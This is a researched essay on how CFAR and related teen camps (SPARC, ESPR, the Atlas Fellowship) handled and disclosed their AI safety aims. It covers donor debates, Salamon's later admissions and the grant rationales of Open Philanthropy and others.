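Some people who objected to the new focus thought AI safety was extremely important. They told Salamon that CFAR should stay cause-neutral for that reason, because a neutral organization could attract people whom an explicit focus on AI would put off. One commenter summed up CFAR's role until then as "Come for the rationality, stay for the x-risk" (existential risk).

This argument for neutrality is strange because it recommends a neutral presentation in order to help one cause, so only what newcomers saw would be neutral. Its prediction about recruitment may well have been right. Another reader, who did not think AI safety was important, wrote that he must be one of the varied participants. He was happy that CFAR was being explicit about its goals, but he didn't like them.

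An attendee who had greatly enjoyed CFAR's workshop that May gave more direct evidence, saying they had been willing to go partly because CFAR was separate from MIRI, "or at least pretends to be separate". The attendee fully supported rationality as a project but was "super skeptical" of much of MIRI's work on AI, and worried that a connection with it would be socially damaging. They knew that the two organizations shared staff and an office, but still found the workshop's apparent distance from AI safety attractive, and suspected that others felt the same.

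Another objection came from a lawyer who worked on homelessness and had attended one of the earliest minicamps. The lawyer argued that cause-neutrality protected CFAR's techniques while they were still being developed. If CFAR officially held that AI risk was the most important cause, and its staff worked and socialized mostly with people who agreed, they would be tempted to discover and teach only ways of reasoning that supported this view. Students would then get the best of the tools that encouraged work on AI risk, which might not be the best tools overall. CFAR might also miss techniques that only people who thought differently would find. The lawyer thought this could happen even if everyone remained perfectly honest.

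He added that AI risk was an especially bad problem for testing such techniques because progress on it is so hard to observe. Anyone can look up the average global temperature, and someone who has worked on nuclear proliferation for ten years without securing a single warhead knows the work is going badly. AI risk has no comparable measure, so an instructor could teach a useless technique for years without finding out.

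The lawyer thought that a series of seminars for people working on AI risk was a good idea and would give CFAR a concrete problem to practice on. But he thought that if CFAR ran four seminars a quarter for AI researchers, instead of two for them and two for the public, the loss of outside ideas would outweigh the gain, and AI risk might even increase.

Salamon's supporters answered the lawyer mainly with arguments about coordination. One wrote that people can plan together more easily when they all know the others are committed to AI safety, and that CFAR would undermine this if it kept presenting itself as roughly neutral. The same commenter thought that giving up neutrality might also persuade some people to take the cause more seriously. These are real benefits, but they do not answer the worry about bias, because the lawyer expected the techniques to go wrong in groups where everyone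 knows that everyone else agrees.

Another reader proposed a thought experiment to test the two positions. Two copies of CFAR start with the same team and work separately for two years, one on rationality in general and the other on AI safety. Each then writes a curriculum for the other. If the general group produced a better course for AI researchers than the specialists did, the lawyer would have been right about the drawbacks of specializing. CFAR had no practical way to run the experiment.

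Another critic, who agreed that AI safety mattered, feared that participants would face more pressure to accept the community's consensus instead of thinking the question through. This was a particular problem for Salamon, because her case for the new focus depended on the quality of people's thinking. The critic also worried that people might suspect an underlying agenda in anything run by an organization with an AI safety mission, even if CFAR's staff pursued rationality sincerely. The critic preferred to have two organizations, with the more traditional one keeping CFAR's name.

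The lawyer expected to stop his modest annual gifts to CFAR. Another donor had already stopped, and said he would give more than before to a cause-neutral replacement. He had long suspected CFAR of favoring certain causes, which had made him hesitate to give, and once CFAR confirmed it, he was against giving "even 1 cent". His case suggests that CFAR's earlier ambiguity had also discouraged at least one supporter of general rationality training.

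### CFAR's replies

In her second post, Salamon divided cause-neutrality into parts CFAR could keep and parts it could not. CFAR would try to give participants all the information they would want from their own point of view, even if its staff thought some of it misleading or likely to lead to the wrong conclusion. It would introduce them to skilled thinkers with differing opinions and let participants' own values and arguments develop, whichever side this favored. She also wrote that CFAR should do nothing that would "work less well if the algorithm behind it were known".

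The last of these is the most demanding, because it rules out any method of influence that works only if participants don't know about it. It is also a standard for judging CFAR's earlier conduct. The May attendee's comment suggests that the workshops had been more attractive to some people when the connection with AI safety was less prominent.

Salamon wrote that CFAR could not give equal emphasis to every use of rationality because it was "too small to pursue all opportunities without horrible dilution". Readers quoted this passage back to her under *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety*. This is a reasonable defense of having priorities, but it does not explain why CFAR had been slow to declare them.

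She partly apologized on that point in a footnote, writing that she had "goofed this up historically", most notably with two colleagues, Val and Julia, who had joined in 2012 intending to build a cause-neutral organization. She attributed most such lapses of integrity to poor planning "rather than strategic deviousness", and compared them to telling a friend that a project will be done by Tuesday and then not doing it. If staff who joined CFAR in its first year could misunderstand its purpose, participants who came for a few days were unlikely to understand it better.

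Salamon found the idea of a second organization interesting but guessed that there was not enough money or staff to run a good one. The critic who had proposed it guessed the opposite. As a smaller step, Salamon mentioned that Julia Galef, one of CFAR's founders, was about to start a project called Convergence, which would help effective altruists and people in technology and academia talk through their disagreements. It would begin under CFAR's auspices but take no position on AI.

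Salamon also had to explain the new focus to people who might give instead to MIRI, an AI safety research group. When one of them asked whether CFAR's forthcoming posts might change his mind, she answered that both organizations were "very good buys this year" and that she expected the case for MIRI to be somewhat more straightforward. By the end of 2016, donors who followed LessWrong could see CFAR making its case alongside MIRI.

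### What donors understood by 2019

In 2019, one donor wrote that nearly all of CFAR's activity was "motivated by their effects on people who are likely to impact AI", and that as a donor he therefore did not distinguish much between its types of workshop. Another commenter, who thanked him and called him "Peter", added that Salamon had recently connected CFAR's various activities with its mission in a public Q&A, probably *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA*.

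Peter wrote as an outsider, so his comment is better evidence of what donors believed than of what CFAR's staff intended. He also thought CFAR probably could not predict which people would come to prioritize AI, so nobody should expect it to admit only those who were likely to. On this view, one cannot infer a program's purpose from its typical participant, because CFAR could have run a workshop for the sake of AI safety even if it was full of people with no plans to work on AI.

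A CFAR staff member admitted that it had been "really quite bad at explaining its goals" to funders, effective altruists and even its own people. He regularly met people who had dealt extensively with CFAR but still seriously misunderstood what it was trying to achieve. He thought this was partly because it was hard to describe how CFAR had an impact, especially where it did not involve career changes, but mostly because CFAR had communicated poorly.

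### Salamon's later account

In June 2022 Salamon published *Comment reply*, a post on why CFAR had made less progress than one might have hoped towards an art of rationality that helps people with hard problems such as AI risk. A reader commented that he did not know how open CFAR had been about mixing rationality training with "AI-Safety evangelism". Salamon answered that its transparency had "varied by year", and so had the mixture, because different people at CFAR were attempting different things. She was unsure when CFAR had restored AI to its public statements and guessed 2016. A reply on 11 June linked to the announcement and confirmed that it was late that year.

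According to Salamon, AI safety remained a "substantial motivation" for her after CFAR dropped it from its official material, though she thought that Galef and some others did not share this motivation. It led her to try to keep control of the organization and to want certain subjects in the curriculum, such as Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It also influenced her "choices of who to admit". From about 2015 CFAR also ran some specialized AI safety programs, but the main workshops still had no explicit AI content.

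She included Bayes' theorem because she thought people needed it, or would at least find it helpful, to follow the argument for AI risk. This is understandable, since the argument asks people to assign a probability to something that has never happened. Another commenter disagreed because he thought the argument was simple enough for anyone to follow. A short story about postage stamps had convinced him of the danger about fifteen years earlier, when he knew nothing about Bayesian reasoning.

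Participants could not have detected an AI safety motive from CFAR's classes or admissions. Any course on reasoning under uncertainty might teach Bayes' theorem, which is just as useful for medical tests or business decisions, and the instructor's reason for choosing it would not make the lesson less true or less well taught. Applicants see only their own admissions result. If CFAR preferred applicants who seemed likely to contribute to AI safety, it could change whom participants met and talked to without mentioning AI in class.

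Salamon did not say how often this preference decided an application or how much of the curriculum she had influenced. She was recalling events from up to ten years earlier and said she was unsure of some dates. But she had no obvious reason to exaggerate an account that reflects poorly on her, and the account fits her 2016 footnote about colleagues who had expected a neutral organization.

In a later exchange about the early website, she went further than the footnote and called CFAR's public statements "deceptive, in a fairly common but nevertheless bad way". CFAR's staff had held several conflicting visions, and they tended not to contradict supporters who expected all of them to come true. In fundraising appeals, they tried not to disappoint any of these hopes, when it would have been more honorable to settle their priorities and state them. Her 2016 explanation was a missed deadline,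 which is an oversight, whereas people who leave a supporter's mistaken hope uncorrected have usually noticed it.

A colleague who had also spoken publicly for CFAR rejected this description of his own statements and doubted that it fit most of Salamon's. He said he had tried unusually hard to avoid such dishonesty. Someone who worked at CFAR from 2017 to 2021 recalled that the staff tried many times to agree on their goals and largely failed. They said many employees mainly wanted to improve people's reasoning in general, each in their own way. If so, any single sentence about CFAR's purpose would have misrepresented someone on the staff. That makes the vagueness easier to understand, although CFAR could have told donors that its staff disagreed.

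Salamon also came to think that CFAR's financing had been a problem. She had liked charging for workshops because it made CFAR answer to the people it taught rather than a third party who wanted to change how others thought. She admitted that this was ironic, because CFAR had been helping MIRI and taking money from donors concerned about AI risk, while some of the people it taught were hobbyists who "weren't necessarily looking for that".

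### The relaunch

CFAR has since restarted under Salamon, with new workshops, a new appeal for donations and a new name, "a Center for Applied Rationality" or aCFAR. The "a" allows for other centers with other ideas. Someone who worked for CFAR in 2013 noticed "a bigger emphasis on a receptive posture to the world" than at that time, when success meant things like being more comfortable with uncertainty and more willing to try low-risk gambles with a small chance of a large reward. The new team is also developing a concept it calls "who-ness", which one donor thought was close to taste.

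The same donor's complaint about AI was nearly the opposite of those from 2016. He thought the new CFAR treated rationality too much as a matter of human technique alone, when people would increasingly reason with AI tools from 2026 onward. He had used one such tool to plan backwards from a goal, and he recommended others for making rough numerical estimates and mediating disagreements. He acknowledged that CFAR might reasonably leave the subject to another center.

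## Grants for teenagers: SPARC and the European summer program

### The first grant and the idea behind it

In 2015, the Future of Life Institute granted SPARC $88,050 over three years as part of a round of awards for work on AI safety. The institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists the grant under conferences and education, beside Anna Salamon's project to teach rationality skills to AI researchers. Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy funded these awards, according to *Teaching Today's AI Students To Be Tomorrow's Ethical Leaders* (Davey, 2018), an interview with SPARC's director, the mathematician Yan Zhang. Open Philanthropy was therefore probably helping to fund SPARC indirectly before it made its own grant.

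Jacob Steinhardt applied for the grant with the proposal described earlier, which aimed to make AI safety research "a primary consideration" in students' choice of career. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Summer Program in Applied Rationality and Cognition* (2023), many of the classes would be about AI and related technical subjects, but only two would be about AI's effects on society.

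Steinhardt's camp might help AI safety by leading students into AI safety research, or by making students who would have gone into AI anyway more careful researchers. Paul Christiano relied on the second possibility in *SPARC* (Christiano, 2017), a set of slides that the institute later put online. He argued that the organizers could identify high school students with a significant chance of becoming top researchers, and that more thoughtful researchers would make technology more beneficial. If he was right, a count of alumni at AI safety organizations would miss much of the benefit, since a thoughtful alumnus at an ordinary AI laboratory would also be a success. But it is much harder to measure how thoughtful researchers are than to find out where they work.

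The idea of using the camp to reduce AI risk predated the grant. In 2012 the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, included SPARC in a series of posts on how to "purchase AI risk reduction". The institute's research required new mathematics, so it wanted young mathematicians and computer scientists. According to *Reaching young math/compsci talent* (2012), young people were more open to radical ideas such as AI risk, less settled in their careers, and better at inventing new mathematics. Readers disputed the last point and cited conflicting studies of age and achievement. SPARC would cost roughly $30,000 and have no classes on existential risk, but it would "attract young talent toward efficient altruism in general".

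One reader asked whether SPARC would be more effective than established mathematics camps such as Ross and PROMYS. Someone apparently from the institute replied that those camps didn't teach what SPARC taught, "and they don't put these young students into contact with us". The reader was not convinced, arguing that the established camps had very good teachers and more money, so it might be better to leave the mathematics to them and recruit some of their students a few years later.

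This exchange is unusually good evidence for the recruitment theory, because the institute expected SPARC to help with AI risk even though the subject would not be on the timetable. The institute was only one of the parties, however, and it was writing for people who already cared about AI risk. Other organizers gave broader reasons. Andrew Critch thought that mathematically gifted teenagers often keep their analytical skills in a separate compartment and never apply them to their own lives or to the world. Critch, in *SPARC 2013 curriculum development workshop*, set out three teaching objectives:

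- mathematical tools for understanding large decisions, such as basic machine learning methods and ways to compare the efficiency of charities;
- the skill of noticing cognitive biases, for instance in choosing a career or a project;
- productivity and social skills, so that students could join teams working on important problems.

AI safety isn't on this list, though each item would be useful to somebody deciding whether to work on it. Critch did mention AI safety when he looked for funders. His undated appeal, *Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) Fundraising*, probably from 2015, cited an open letter by AI experts about the technical challenges of AI safety as an example of why the world needed its best analytical minds to be conscientious. SPARC's alumni may well have reasoned better after the program, but as evidence that it was "actually working", Critch pointed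 to the groups they had formed or joined at Harvard and MIT, which were concerned with effective altruism and the future of humanity.

### Open Philanthropy's reasons in 2016

Open Philanthropy's first grant to SPARC was $304,000 over two years, more than three times as large as the Future of Life Institute's. It provided $137,000 for 2016 and $167,000 for 2017, each more than SPARC's 2015 budget.

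Open Philanthropy admitted that it could not easily assess SPARC's impact, because the program was young and its students were still in high school. It relied instead on its high opinion of several instructors, conversations with people who knew the camp, and the students' records in mathematics. An outsider could check only the students' records. Two of the instructors, Christiano and Steinhardt, were among Open Philanthropy's technical advisors when it evaluated MIRI that year, so its trust in them was well informed but not detached.

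Open Philanthropy then connected the program to effective altruism, in which several instructors had a strong interest. It thought that if SPARC became a stronger program, some of the most mathematically talented young people in the United States might also take an interest in effective altruism, "and therefore in causes we are likely to support". It gave the risks of advanced AI as an example of the issues it hoped students would become aware of. This connection to AI safety is looser than the one in Steinhardt's proposal, where AI safety research was a leading career option from the start.

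Apart from any effect on the students, Open Philanthropy wanted the grant to free staff for other work. The first of its six goals for the grant was to reduce the time that Steinhardt, Christiano and other staff spent on the camp's logistics. The grant would help pay for a logistics manager whom SPARC was to share with CFAR. Steinhardt also raised money from companies, and he told Open Philanthropy that without the grant he would have to spend more time on this and might not succeed.

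Open Philanthropy said only that several of these people did "important other work". Christiano and Steinhardt both worked on AI and were interested in its risks, so it is reasonable to suppose that some of the time saved would go to AI safety. The grant might then have been worthwhile even if no student changed plans, as long as the manager saved a few very able researchers several weeks a year.

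The remaining goals were mostly organizational: a better-run camp, cash reserves, room to expand, and less dependence on the current volunteers. Only the plan for more alumni events directly concerned the program's effect on students.

For its follow-up, Open Philanthropy planned to ask whom SPARC had hired as manager, who supervised that person and how well, what SPARC had been able to do as a result, how much time the organizers had saved, and how the corporate fundraising had gone. It did not plan to ask whether any students had become interested in effective altruism or AI risk. For the CFAR grant two months later, it did ask about changes in participants' career plans. The difference may be because teenagers are years away from a career, but SPARC could have asked them about their interests at the end of the camp and again a year later.

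Open Philanthropy could therefore renew the grant without finding out whether its main hope for the students had come true. It did so in January 2018, granting $560,000 over two years, which nearly doubled its annual support. It repeated that it expected the program to expand some students' horizons and hoped it would increase their impact on the world, but it reported no results from the first two years.

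### How the stated aim varied

Open Philanthropy worded its aims for the two camps differently over the years. The table also includes a grant to FABRIC, the Prague nonprofit that now runs the European camp.

| Grant | Aim that Open Philanthropy stated |
|---|---|
| SPARC, May 2016 | Awareness of effective altruism and issues important to its community, including AI risk |
| ESPR, May 2017 | Orienting students to problems that Open Philanthropy considered high impact |
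| SPARC, January 2018 | Awareness of effective altruism and issues important to its community |
| ESPR, 2019 | A stronger community of people focused on reducing global catastrophic risks |
| ESPR, May 2022 | The same as in 2019 |
| SPARC, August 2022 | Projects and ideas related to effective altruism and global catastrophic risk reduction |
| FABRIC, 2024 | The same as for ESPR in 2019 |
| SPARC, August 2024 | None, apart from the name of the funding area |

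Open Philanthropy named AI risk only on its 2016 page, as an example of "issues important to the effective altruism community". Its short 2018 renewal page repeated the phrase without the example, but referred readers to the 2016 page for its reasons for the grant, so the omission does not show that Open Philanthropy had lost interest in AI risk.

"Global catastrophic risks" are risks of worldwide disaster, including those from pandemics, nuclear war and AI. The term is broader than AI safety but narrower than effective altruism, which also includes global poverty and animal welfare. The later phrases don't show how much of Open Philanthropy's interest in the camps was about AI.

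Good Ventures uses the term "longtermism" for SPARC's 2022 grant where Open Philanthropy uses "global catastrophic risk reduction". The two terms would give a parent different ideas of the camp, since someone can work to prevent pandemics purely for the sake of people alive today, without being a longtermist.

The May 2022 ESPR grant has a similar discrepancy. Open Philanthropy listed it under growing the community focused on global catastrophic risks, while Good Ventures listed it under "growing and empowering the EA community". Because this kind of difference recurs, it is probably not a clerical error. But the texts do not show which version came first or why they differ, so they do not support any inference about motive.

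In August 2024 Open Philanthropy gave SPARC a final $180,000 for operational support, which it called an "exit grant." Good Ventures describes the grant the same way. Neither explains the exit or says what it hoped students would go on to do. The lack of a stated aim is weak evidence, because a funder that is leaving has less need to justify the program.

### The money for the European program

Open Philanthropy spent far more on ESPR than on SPARC but explained its ESPR grants in much less detail. The first, in 2017, was $340,000 over two years. Open Philanthropy was "excited" about it because it expected ESPR to turn participants towards problems that Open Philanthropy considered high impact, though it did not name them. It gave another $510,000 over two years after ESPR became independent of CFAR. The 2022 grant was $4,715,000, more than fifteen times the first SPARC grant of $304,000.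 Open Philanthropy described the 2022 grant in a few sentences, but had written a long page on the first SPARC grant that covered its reservations, goals and follow-up questions.

Open Philanthropy's *FABRIC — General Support* records a further grant of $1,436,000 over two years, which Longterm Wiki's page of the same name dates to February 2024. Together with the ten grants counted earlier, it brings the total for CFAR, the two camps and FABRIC to about $11.2 million. The grant was for FABRIC's camps in general, so only some of it would have gone to ESPR.

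The most direct claim that these camps were good value came from the Long-Term Future Fund, which was not funding either of them at the time. The fund's *August 2019* (2019) explains a $23,000 grant to Stag Lynn, a Latvian olympiad medalist who wanted to spend a year improving his technical skills to contribute to AI safety. Lynn had helped both camps find and select strong participants, and had suggested curriculum changes that gave students more opportunities to think independently. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, added in parentheses that he considered ESPR and SPARC "among the most cost-effective ways" to get excellent people interested in topics relevant to the long-term future.

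Habryka also wrote that both camps introduced students to "core ideas in EA and AI safety". This is a plainer description than Open Philanthropy gave in 2018 or 2019, and it came from someone who followed the camps closely. The remark shows that an informed funder thought highly of the camps as a way to recruit people, but it is weak evidence that they were cost-effective. Habryka gave no figures, named no alternatives, and was writing in support of Lynn, not evaluating the camps. He wrote his comments because Alex Zhu, the manager who recommended the grant, shared a home with Lynn.

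### What the camps taught and what they told students

Christiano's slides described SPARC as a 12-day camp for 30 students, with 30 hours of class plus labs and a lot of discussion. He grouped its topics under mathematics and computer science, "decision-making and being a human", and "the world outside". The students were already very good at quantitative thinking, and the camp encouraged them to think just as rigorously about a much broader range of subjects. He thought this might give many of them a head start of several years. He also noted that the organizers had added an explicit discussion of the impacts and ethics of AI "this year".

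By 2016 and 2017, SPARC was holding considerably more classes on machine learning, AI safety and existential risk. Davey reported over ten across the two years. Steinhardt taught "Machine Learning" and "Tensorflow", named after a software library. Christiano taught "Irresponsible Futurism" and "Effective Do-Gooding", and another instructor taught one on long-term thinking about AI and automation.

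If each class lasted an hour and each camp had about 30 hours of class, the ten AI classes over two summers would be about a sixth of the curriculum. The share for AI safety was smaller, because several of the ten were technical and would have suited any computer science camp. Students could also have missed some of the ten, since SPARC made half its classes optional in 2017. Even this crude estimate shows that SPARC was not mainly a course on AI risk.

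SPARC's founders believed that conversations after class often had more effect than the classes, and they set aside time for one-on-one talks and group discussions. SPARC taught the core ideas of effective altruism, and Zhang said that staff also had many conversations with students about it, but that "we don't push the students to become EA". Davey added that they didn't push students towards AI either. Guest speakers came from OpenAI, technology companies such as Dropbox, and Open Philanthropy, which was paying for much of the camp.

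Zhang said SPARC's official position was to help students become leaders in their communities, "whether it's AI, academia, medicine, or law". Steinhardt's 2015 proposal had put much more weight on AI. Both accounts appeared on the Future of Life Institute's website, and they are compatible, since an instructor can present AI safety as an excellent career without pressing anyone to choose it.

SPARC's short descriptions for students do not mention AI or effective altruism. SPARC (2021) offered to help gifted teenagers become better at quantitative work and use what they learned on "themselves and the world". The Center for Applied Rationality's *Sponsored Projects* has nearly the same sentence. On its 2024 home page, *Quantitative rigor meets personal growth*, the camp promised small classes on subjects from causal modeling to cognitive science, talks by academics, chief executives and philanthropists,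 and questions such as "How can we think more clearly and better achieve our goals?"

SPARC used almost the same text for its 2026 camp in *Quantitative rigor meets personal growth*. It also appealed to donors that year, so the two descriptions can be compared closely. The appeal, *Supplementing Summer Program for Applied Rationality and Cognition 2026 (SPARC)*, appeared on Manifund, a site where donors choose projects to fund. In it, SPARC listed "AI literacy (more safety oriented)" among the main skills it teaches. It described AI safety classes whose teachers had worked at MATS and BlueDot, two organizations that train people for the field, and guest talks from the AI company Anthropic. It also said that its students were interested in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally.

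The appeal to donors for the 2026 camp showed that AI safety was on the timetable, but students would not have learned this from the home page. The home page is still an accurate summary of most of the camp. The appeal gives as much space to other things, including type theory, topology, a class on markets, and a past project in which students built a zip line to carry food between two buildings.

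The appeal also shows that SPARC no longer depends on funders who care about AI risk. The camp costs between $100,000 and $150,000 a year for about 30 students, and it had $120,000 from "quant sponsors" (quantitative trading firms). These firms have their own reasons to support the camp because they hire gifted mathematicians. SPARC wanted other donors so that the firms would not be its only sponsors. Trading firms and AI safety funders are both willing to pay for the same ten-day camp, which suggests that much of its value to funders lies in who attends.

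ESPR was more open about AI safety in its public descriptions. ESPR (2021) listed it among the camp's topics, along with game theory, cryptography, mathematical logic, communication styles and cognitive science, and named the existential risk researcher Shahar Avin as a past speaker. The camp's stated goal was to help students develop quantitative skills and learn techniques "applicable to all walks of life". *Rationality camps in Oxford for 16-20 yo*, the organizers' call for applications on LessWrong, gave a similar list of topics.

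The list of topics in *Apply to ESPR and PAIR 2026* has "AI" where earlier lists have "AI safety". FABRIC now also runs a separate camp, the Program on AI and Reasoning (PAIR), where students learn how current AI systems work and how they relate to theories of the human mind. The organizers warned that lists of topics "don't quite cover what the camps are About". They thought much of the benefit came from being around peers and older people who want to understand how the world works and how they might change it. They named "Caring about things is good, actually" as one theme, so a teenager who read the post would at least know that the camp was meant to affect more than their mathematics.

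Outsiders have described ESPR in very different ways. Davey called it "explicitly focused on AI risk" in 2018, which is hard to reconcile with ESPR's own lists of six or more subjects, only one of which is AI safety. *European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR)*, a notice from Homerton College, Cambridge, presents it as a camp on mathematical and computer science subjects, recommended by several current Cambridge students. The college's description is closer to the curriculum. Davey may have been repeating what people involved in SPARC understood ESPR's purpose to be, but he did not attribute the phrase to anyone.

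### Former students' accounts

The most detailed account by a former student, Chen's *Things SPARC*, is almost entirely about everyday skills. Chen attended in 2013 and 2014, returned as a counselor in 2015, and estimated that he had picked up at SPARC perhaps a quarter of the life skills he regularly used. Besides technical classes on Bayes' theorem and similar subjects, he remembered one on posture, one on working out why he avoided exercise, and one on expanding his comfort zone, in which he learned to climb trees.

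Chen then listed twelve things the camp had taught him, such as being more protective of his time, telling 90 percent confidence from 70 percent, and being more willing to take unconventional paths. The list does not mention AI or effective altruism. If SPARC was already trying to interest students in these subjects, either it did not succeed with Chen or he did not think it worth reporting. He stressed the importance of the other students, writing that it is very hard to become good at reflection in isolation and that SPARC gave him a group of people who encouraged one another to think about rationality.

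In March 2018 Chen added a warning that his description now seemed much less accurate. His own views had changed a good deal, and SPARC had "changed direction substantially" since 2015. He did not say what the new direction was. The change may be connected to Open Philanthropy's first grant and the larger number of classes on AI, which date from the same years, but Chen could equally have meant the classes on social skills that Zhang favored.

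Another former student was more explicit about the camp's origins, writing in the LessWrong post *SPARC applications are now live* that people around CFAR had started SPARC "to get math students interested in AI alignment and EA", and that its focus had since broadened. (AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend.) The writer had attended only the year before and may have been repeating what others had said. The statement fits the Singularity Institute's 2012 plans, though it leaves out Critch's wider aims. It also shows that the original purpose was no secret among alumni by then.

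This writer did not seem to mind. The camp had been "sufficiently incredible" to recommend, chiefly because of meeting people of the same age who took the same ideas seriously. Both alumni were encouraging others to apply, so their posts are not a fair sample of opinion. A student who found the camp dull or felt pressed to adopt its ideas would have had less reason to write about it. But both alumni agree with the organizers in valuing the company at least as highly as the lessons.

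### The Atlas Fellowship

In 2022 Open Philanthropy put much more money into another program for teenagers, the Atlas Fellowship. Its founders included Jonas Vollmer and Ashley Lin. According to *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship* (2022), the program offered about 100 students from around the world a $50,000 scholarship and a free summer program. Applicants could be as young as 14. The FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed later that year, also funded the fellowship.

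Open Philanthropy initially gave the Atlas Fellowship $5,000,000 to help students pursue "highly impactful careers", as part of its work to grow the community of people reducing global catastrophic risks. Good Ventures' *Atlas Fellowship — Scholarships and Summer Program for Students* instead describes the community as people working to "improve the long-run future". For a second grant, of $1,800,000 in December 2022, Open Philanthropy referred to global catastrophic risk reduction and Good Ventures to the EA community, the same discrepancy as with ESPR. Good Ventures' *Atlas Fellowship — General Support (2023)* (2023) records a further $2,000,000 in April 2023.

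These three grants total $8.8 million, about five times what Open Philanthropy gave SPARC in its own grants between 2016 and 2024. The Future Fund gave another $5 million, according to the EA Forum's *Atlas Fellowship*.

Like SPARC, Atlas selected very able students and brought them together for about eleven days. But Open Philanthropy described Atlas's work as developing "large-scale talent search and scholarship programs", so it was paying partly for the search itself. SPARC had always searched for talent too, mostly through mathematics competitions, but Open Philanthropy had never described that as the program's work.

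The Atlas Fellowship's website described it as a highly selective scholarship for students interested in "science, philosophy, and the future". The founders believed that thoughtful young people could fix the broken parts of civilization, and wanted to raise their ambitions. They told students that Open Philanthropy funded the program, so an applicant could have found the funder's reasons with a single search. The website's description of the scholarship does not specify which parts of civilization the funder most wanted to see fixed.

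The scholarships also made Atlas much more expensive per student than SPARC. At SPARC's 2026 costs, $50,000 would pay for between ten and fifteen places at the camp. By the earlier formula, Atlas would have needed at least ten times as many counterfactual career changes per student to be as cost-effective as SPARC, unless the scholarships attracted students whose later work was worth far more. They may have, since $50,000 could draw applicants who would never have heard of a rationality camp. But they could equally have attracted people who wanted the money and had little interest in the ideas.

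Atlas ran five programs in 2022 for 111 fellows from 18 countries. In November 2023, about a year and a half after announcing Atlas, its founders were winding it down.

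## Programs that announced their AI safety purpose

CFAR also ran programs for adults that it openly announced as being about AI risk. They used many of the same reasoning exercises as its general workshops. These programs are the closest thing to a test of what CFAR would have lost by being equally open about the rest of its work.

### The workshop for AI students

In 2015, the Future of Life Institute recommended $111,757 for Salamon's project "Specialized rationality skills for the AI research community", in the same round that paid for SPARC. Kumar (2016) published the project summary in *AI Researcher Anna Salamon*. Salamon argued that AI researchers must be able to reason carefully about the technology's risks and about how to keep a superintelligent system aligned with human values. She argued that intelligence alone would not be enough, because even people with a very high IQ have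 many cognitive biases, which she thought were especially likely to distort judgments about AI alignment. She added that leaders in the young field had found it crucial to know the research on bias well and to practice overcoming it.

The claim about intelligent people is reasonable, but the rest is less well supported. Salamon did not say which biases she meant, or whether they lead researchers to take AI risk too lightly or too seriously. Her evidence that training helps was the experience of people who already worked on alignment, and they might have made the same progress without the training.

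She proposed a workshop in 2016 to teach 45 of the most promising AI students, from undergraduates to postdocs, the thinking skills most relevant to alignment. CFAR would then keep in touch with the students, help them "stay in contact with the alignment issue", and encourage them to spread the skills through the field. This follow-up was closer to recruitment than to teaching, since it would have been of little use to a student who thought carefully about AI risk and decided the risk was overblown.

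In its May newsletter, MIRI (2016) advertised a free CFAR workshop for machine learning researchers and students. This was probably "CFAR for ML", which CFAR held that September with the institute's money. In a comment on Arthur's *AIRCS Workshop*, an organizer later described it as a one-off experiment that combined most of a standard CFAR workshop with an extra day of discussion about AI alignment. The training was therefore less specialized than the project's title suggested. The workshop also seems to have had only 23 participants, about half the number proposed.

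The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) lists 15 workshops, five academic courses and over 40 academic publications from all its AI safety grants. These totals cannot show whether CFAR's students reasoned better afterwards or went on to work on alignment.

Open Philanthropy provided about a sixth of this round ($1,186,000 of $7.1 million), so it helped fund an openly AI-focused CFAR workshop in the same year that it made its first grant for CFAR's general workshops.

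### The summer fellows program

The MIRI Summer Fellows Program, which began in 2015, went much further into technical research. In *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open*, CFAR and MIRI invited mathematicians, computer scientists and programmers with "a serious interest in making technical progress" on AI alignment to the program's fifth year, in 2019. Over two weeks, participants would get an overview of CFAR's rationality training and an introduction to MIRI's perspective on AI safety, then spend several days on open research questions with MIRI's staff.

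The organizers wanted participants to improve in four areas:

- understanding what drives their own thinking, so that they could allow for their biases;
- noticing gaps in an argument, particularly in predictions about AI;
- knowing the main disagreements among leaders in the field and the arguments on each side;
- making progress on new research questions while keeping watch on how they were thinking.

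Participants could try the reasoning exercises on a research problem within days, which gave the exercises an immediate use that they lacked in a general workshop. Another edition, 18 days long, also combined reasoning exercises with research. *AI Summer Fellows Program applications open* lists CFAR's own skills first, including advanced material that CFAR normally taught only to workshop alumni.

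Admission was selective. In 2019, staff interviewed finalists in the first half of April and then accepted, rejected or waitlisted them. Food and lodging were free at CFAR's venue in Bodega Bay, north of San Francisco.

Applicants could therefore learn what the program was about and whose view of the subject they would hear. MIRI's interest in hiring them was less obvious, because the organizers described the program's aims in terms of skills. Open Philanthropy had valued the program in 2016 because it appeared to have supplied MIRI with researchers. Several days of joint research would also have let MIRI's staff see how a potential colleague worked.

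### AI Risk for Computer Scientists

In February 2018, CFAR and MIRI began a series of shorter workshops, AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS). The organizers gave different figures for the workshops' frequency, from one every two months to about nine a year, with around 15 participants each. The last ones took place in early 2020, before the COVID-19 pandemic, so the series offered roughly 180 to 270 places.

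On the application page for its AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops, MIRI promised "four days of leveling up thinking on AI risk". The workshops mixed rationality training, loosely similar to CFAR's, with sessions on forecasting, on where different people think the technical problems lie, and on possible research paths. MIRI looked for participants in communities whose style of thinking seemed suited to these problems, such as functional programmers, who build software largely out of mathematical functions. It also invited others, including the president of EA France, whose doctorate was in economics.

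The organizers kept changing the balance of material, and by early 2020 a larger share covered AI risk and the biases that seem to arise when people discuss it. This mix was closer to the specialized training Salamon had proposed in 2015 than the workshop she ran with that grant had been.

Participants paid nothing, and MIRI covered their travel from anywhere in the world. Part of the money probably came from Open Philanthropy's $2,652,500 grant to MIRI in February 2019 (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*). The grant was for general support, so the amount that went to workshops is unknown.

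Open Philanthropy made this grant under its program on risks from advanced AI, but it still described its interest in CFAR's own workshops in terms of effective altruism. Much the same exercises could therefore serve AI safety or effective altruism, depending on the attendees and the rest of the schedule.

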